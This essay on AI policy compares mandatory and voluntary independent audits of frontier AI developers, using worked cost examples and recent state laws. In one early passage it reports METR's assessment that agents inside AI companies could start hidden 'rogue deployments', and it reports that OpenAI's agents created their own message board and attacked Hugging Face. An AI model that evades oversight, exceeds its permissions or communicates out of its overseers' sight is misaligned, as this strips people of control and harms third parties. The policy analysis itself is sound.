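The proposals contain less about checking the evaluators. Siegel-Singh recommends that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work, which would be a weaker form of Gujarat's repeated readings. Part of the pool could instead pay a second team to redo a random sample of each evaluator's tests. Developers would have to give that team the same access, including to the biological and cyber results that are unsafe to publish.

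## Mandatory or voluntary: the arguments tested

People were arguing about whether to require AI audits before any state had passed a law on them. Many who submitted comments for NTIA's 2024 work on AI accountability wanted mandatory rules, while others thought voluntary commitments to audits or independent evaluations would be enough. About three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced AI, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. Specialists disagree less about whether testing is good than about who should do it and what should happen when a developer refuses testing or fails it.

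### Developers that say no

The simplest argument for a mandate is that the riskiest developers can decline a voluntary check. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, said that the companies' moves towards transparency were good but "only based on their goodwill", which he did not think sufficient (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

A White House official took the opposite view in the same article, saying that the companies know the most about AI ("these people are not 12-year-olds") and are free to slow down their own models if they think the situation is dire. This addresses the companies' competence, but Papadatos was worried about their incentives. A company can understand a risk and still want to release its model before its competitors do.

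A better reply is that voluntary access has already gone further than a sceptic might have expected. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation, but expected the danger to grow within months. In July, OpenAI's agents set up their own message board and attacked Hugging Face.

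So voluntary access produced a useful warning, but none of the four companies had a duty to act on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) had already argued in April that pre-release tests are of limited use if a company isn't obliged to listen to the testers. A duty to hire a verifier would not fix this on its own. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

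### A worked example of opting in

In an invented example, an audit costs $5 million and certification is worth $20 million in extra sales and legal protection. A bad finding costs the developer $100 million, including the value of the certificate it fails to get. A developer would join a voluntary scheme if the audit fee plus its expected loss from a bad finding came to less than $20 million.

| Developer | Chance of a bad finding | Audit | Expected cost of a bad finding | Total | Joins? |
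|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | $5m | $5m | $10m | Yes |
| Careless, strict verifier | 30% | $5m | $30m | $35m | No |
| Careless, lenient verifier | 10% | $5m | $10m | $15m | Yes |

If every verifier is strict, only careful developers apply to a voluntary scheme. Buyers can then trust the seal, but nobody examines the careless developers.

If the careless developer can find a lenient verifier, it joins, and buyers can learn little from the seal. With six careful and six careless developers, an average of 5.7 careful ones and 5.4 careless ones would pass. A buyer who picked a certified developer at random would have a 51% chance of getting a careful one, compared with 50% if they picked from all twelve.

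The example assumes that developers know their own odds. Some are probably careless because they think they are safe. A developer that put its chance of a bad finding at 10% when it was really 30% would go to a strict verifier and might receive a bad finding. A voluntary scheme can therefore find problems at overconfident developers, though not at those that know they have something to hide.

A government that wants a strict verifier to check the careless developer has to make up the $15 million difference between $35 million and $20 million. It could make certification more valuable, as Fathom proposed, but that would also reward careful developers that would have joined anyway. If the reward were protection from lawsuits, people harmed by AI would bear part of the cost.

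The alternative is a penalty for staying out, which works only if the developer expects it to cost more than $15 million. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping the penalty, the amount has to exceed $30 million. Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it would have to prove six violations to exceed $15 million. The shortfall in Illinois is even larger because its law awards no certificate. Without that $20 million benefit, the careless developer would stay out unless it expected a penalty above $35 million.

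This makes the Illinois law look weaker than it probably is, because the bad publicity from a missing audit could easily cost a developer more than the fine. But a careless developer could lose less by writing a vague framework instead, which would bring its chance of a bad finding close to zero. The FRONTIER Act is much harder to ignore, because a very large developer that denied its IVO access could owe up to $1 million a day. At that rate, the total would pass $15 million on the sixteenth day.

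### Access that a developer can take back

An evaluator in a voluntary scheme has to worry that companies won't invite it back if it publishes an unfavourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed this worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

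Supporters of voluntary access can argue that contracts would protect evaluators. A developer could promise an evaluator a fixed term, a right to publish and a neutral person to settle disputes, and a court could enforce those promises. But evaluators would know that this protection ends with the contract.

A mandate does not necessarily protect a verifier better than a voluntary arrangement, since Illinois lets a developer drop an auditor that embarrassed it. To secure a particular verifier's position, the law would have to stop the developer from replacing it without a good reason, or let someone else choose the verifier.

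### Costs that competitors avoid

Careful developers also complain, with some justice, that they pay for checks while their competitors do not. Brundage and colleagues made this point about voluntary audits, and several large companies now want the law to cover everyone. CNBC reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in September that "we prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level". Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google called in June for government-overseen audits of frontier models.

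This appears sincere, but it also suits companies that already have safety teams and evaluators. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford. A fee of $5 million a year would be a low barrier, because even a developer at the $500 million threshold would pay only 1% of its revenue, and training a model costs far more. Delay could matter more than the fee, because a company that waits a month for its tests loses a month of sales.

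### Immature tests

The argument against mandatory verification that evaluators take most seriously is that their methods are not good enough yet. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that they cannot yet test a model well enough to be sure how it will behave. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and there is little agreement about the main risks. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations fail to measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. Axios also reports that some evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models.

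All this applies equally to voluntary tests, so it is not a reason to prefer them. It is a good reason not to let a single test decide whether a company may release a model, but a much weaker reason to deny verifiers access to the company, because much of their work needs no new science. For example, verifiers can use ordinary auditing methods to check whether testers got the time they were promised, or whether the incident log matches the raw records.

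### Doing the minimum

Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former State Department and congressional staffer now at CDT, thinks a legal duty can damage the relationship between assessor and company. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then struggle to get support for "deeper changes in companies".

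The Hugging Face investigation gives him some support. When METR pointed out a gap in the transcripts, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, although no law required it to. Had the law required "reasonably necessary" access, a company's lawyers might have argued for weeks over whether the request met that standard. But a legal duty might have produced more information on the subjects OpenAI excluded, such as why its safeguards had failed.

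Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, replies that voluntary testing can be a performance too, because a company may invite evaluators in to reassure the public without sincerely wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Her argument depends on the requirements being strong. New York's hiring law was mandatory, and employers still avoided it. The Gujarat auditors became more honest only when someone other than the firms they audited assigned, paid and checked them.

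O'Shaughnessy's point is most useful as advice about what the legal minimum should be. A company that does only what the law requires will still give the verifier something useful if the law makes it let the verifier question any member of the biology team in private, rather than just produce a document. A company like Anthropic, which gives METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff, might cut back to the legal minimum, but its reasons for offering more would remain, and the law need not stop it from doing so.

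### Rules that age

Early rules may also lock in poor testing methods. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie described this dilemma of acting too soon or too late. Had a 2024 law defined an adequate test as one run through an ordinary interface, it would already be out of date, because evaluators such as Apollo Research now ask to see inside models. A law that named a published set of test questions would go out of date even faster. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on tasks in fields such as law and finance, keeps its questions secret because developers can train their models on published ones, Inc. Russia reports.

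Lawmakers can avoid much of this by writing the duty into the statute and leaving the methods to a regulator or the verifiers. Supporters of voluntary verification could answer that regulators are slow too, and California's SB 813 sets no expiry date for a verifier's designation. But delaying a mandate has not prevented government intervention. In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" for now, according to press reports that Hashim summarises. Hashim was glad that the government had acted at all, but noted that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A company that opposes a verification law because the rules might be crude should compare the law with this arrangement rather than with an absence of government intervention.

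### What a pass would mean

Finally, passing mandatory verification may give false assurance. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Scholl made a similar complaint about Fathom's voluntary market, so making verification optional does not remove the danger.

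If all twelve imaginary developers had to face a strict verifier, an average of 5.7 careful developers and 4.2 careless ones would pass, so only about 58% of those that passed would be careful. In a strict voluntary scheme, every developer with a seal would be careful, because the careless ones would not have applied. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a developer is careful under a mandatory scheme than under an equally strict voluntary one.

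But the mandatory audits would also expose an average of 1.8 careless developers, compared with none under the voluntary audits. This result matters more for catastrophic risk, since one careless developer can do great harm even if the others behave well. It suggests that a mandatory scheme should publish what the verifier found and what it could not examine, instead of awarding seals of approval. Under SB 813, California already issues no certificate.

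### Whether there are enough evaluators

A developer cannot comply with a duty to hire a verifier if none is available. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now". CNBC's figures support his assessment, but they also show that the field is growing fast.

METR secured $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Inc. Russia put its headcount at 25 and reported that the company planned to hire another 10 to 15 people and that its revenue had grown eightfold from 2025.

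Staffing looks like a bigger problem than funding. Auditing twelve developers at $5 million each would cost $60 million a year, less than METR raised in those six months. Anthropic's arrangement with METR involves six researchers. Teams of that size for all twelve developers would require 72 people, far more than METR employs in all its roles. METR lists five partnership projects published between March and August 2026, and three of them concerned Anthropic alone.

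Adding up the staff of different organisations would also overstate what they can do, because the organisations are not interchangeable. Vals mostly measures how well models do professional work, though it also tests for biological and cyber risks. Developers pay for its tests, which co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to students paying to sit an entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. This leaves Vals with the same conflict of interest that worries Scholl. The O'Shaughnessy guidelines recommend that assessors combine expertise in fields ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and also examine the incentives inside a company, but few organisations could do all of that.

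Developers compete with verification organisations for the same people. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a related field, and that the chance to see frontier work from inside may attract people even more than the pay. Some people do move the other way, such as an Anthropic employee who recently left to join METR. But strict rules on independence would shrink an already small group, and a rule against every personal connection to a developer might leave nobody with the right skills. Curi reports, for example, that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended.

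Supporters of a mandate reply that requiring verification would increase the supply of verifiers. Freedman expects an "influx of capital", and Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls the field "dramatically under-invested" compared with similar industries. Freedman is probably right about the capital, and large firms such as Accenture and Booz Allen could also supply staff quickly. But these firms sell other services to AI companies or their customers, and more funding would not quickly produce people with years of experience in drawing out what a model can do. If a law required deep checks of every large developer next year, many of the checks would probably be shallow. Checking only the four or five developers with the most capable models would take perhaps 30 people at METR's level of staffing, which is difficult but plausible.

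### Designs in between

Some proposals would push developers to be verified without requiring all of them to. Governments could, for instance, buy only from verified developers. In the worked example, the careless developer would then seek verification if the contracts raised the value of certification above $35 million. This policy would have no effect on a company that sold nothing to governments.

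It would also be hard for the officials who do the buying. In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that public buyers in the UK can drive the development of AI. They know less than the companies that sell to them, so they may rely on benchmarks set by the industry, or on certifiers they are no better able to judge. And if the best model came from a developer that refused verification, agencies would soon ask for an exception. Vals's programme to evaluate models for US federal agencies suggests another approach, in which the buyer commissions its own tests. If the agency paid for the tests, the evaluator would also have no reason to please the developer.

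Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This association was the beginning of the TÜV inspection organisations. Combining inspection with insurance was a good idea because an insurer that has to pay for explosions has a financial reason to inspect carefully.

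The same incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion against a disaster with a one in a thousand chance each year. Its expected claims are $1 million a year. If a $5 million audit halved the risk, the insurer could afford to cut the premium by about $500,000, a tenth of the audit's price. Insurance would push developers towards verification only if insurers refused to cover them without it and the law or developers' customers required cover. The insurer might also be unable to pay for a disaster much larger than $1 billion, leaving the public to bear the rest.

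The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers cannot pick their auditor. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel-Singh want Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign the audits. They prefer this to testing by a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. The clearinghouse would solve the problem of the lenient verifier in the worked example, so its findings would be credible. But the careless developer, facing an expected cost of $35 million, would stay out. The clearinghouse is therefore a good way to run audits, but it would not fully address catastrophic risk unless Congress later made the fee and the audit compulsory for the largest developers.

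Phased duties address the shortage of evaluators more directly. California has in effect started by regulating the auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law must be registered from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. These rules are sensible to have in place before thousands of companies need auditors. For a handful of frontier developers, though, waiting until 2029 would be hard to justify after the events of 2026.

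A phased duty could also begin with the developers that pose the greatest risk and the checks that evaluators already do well. In the first stage, a verifier would inspect records, repeat some of the developer's tests, and report the results without passing or failing the developer. The law could add a pass mark for a particular danger once separate teams testing the same model regularly reached similar results. The weakness of this approach is that companies would have good reason to delay the move from one stage to the next. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because its duty to hire an IVO starts only after officials have licensed one. A safer law would set a fixed date for the first stage and require a public explanation for any postponement.

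The most promising compromise for frontier AI is a law that requires developers to give verifiers access to their models, staff and incident records, but lets the verifiers decide how to examine them. Verifiers could then change their tests as models changed, without waiting for a new statute.

The developer would not always have to expose its most valuable secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini without either side seeing the other's material. Both approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This shows that the need to protect secrets is a poor reason to refuse such tests, even on a major commercial model. But AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score,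 so the public learned how to run a private test but not how Gemini performed. The method also cannot replace interviews or a search of the incident log.

Mandatory access would leave the choice of verifier open, and a lenient verifier that was free to choose its methods could easily pick undemanding tests. For the few largest developers, the access duty would therefore work best if an outside body assigned the verifiers and had a second team repeat some of their tests. This scheme would face the same court challenges as any Californian mandate, but it could start before the science of AI safety is settled.
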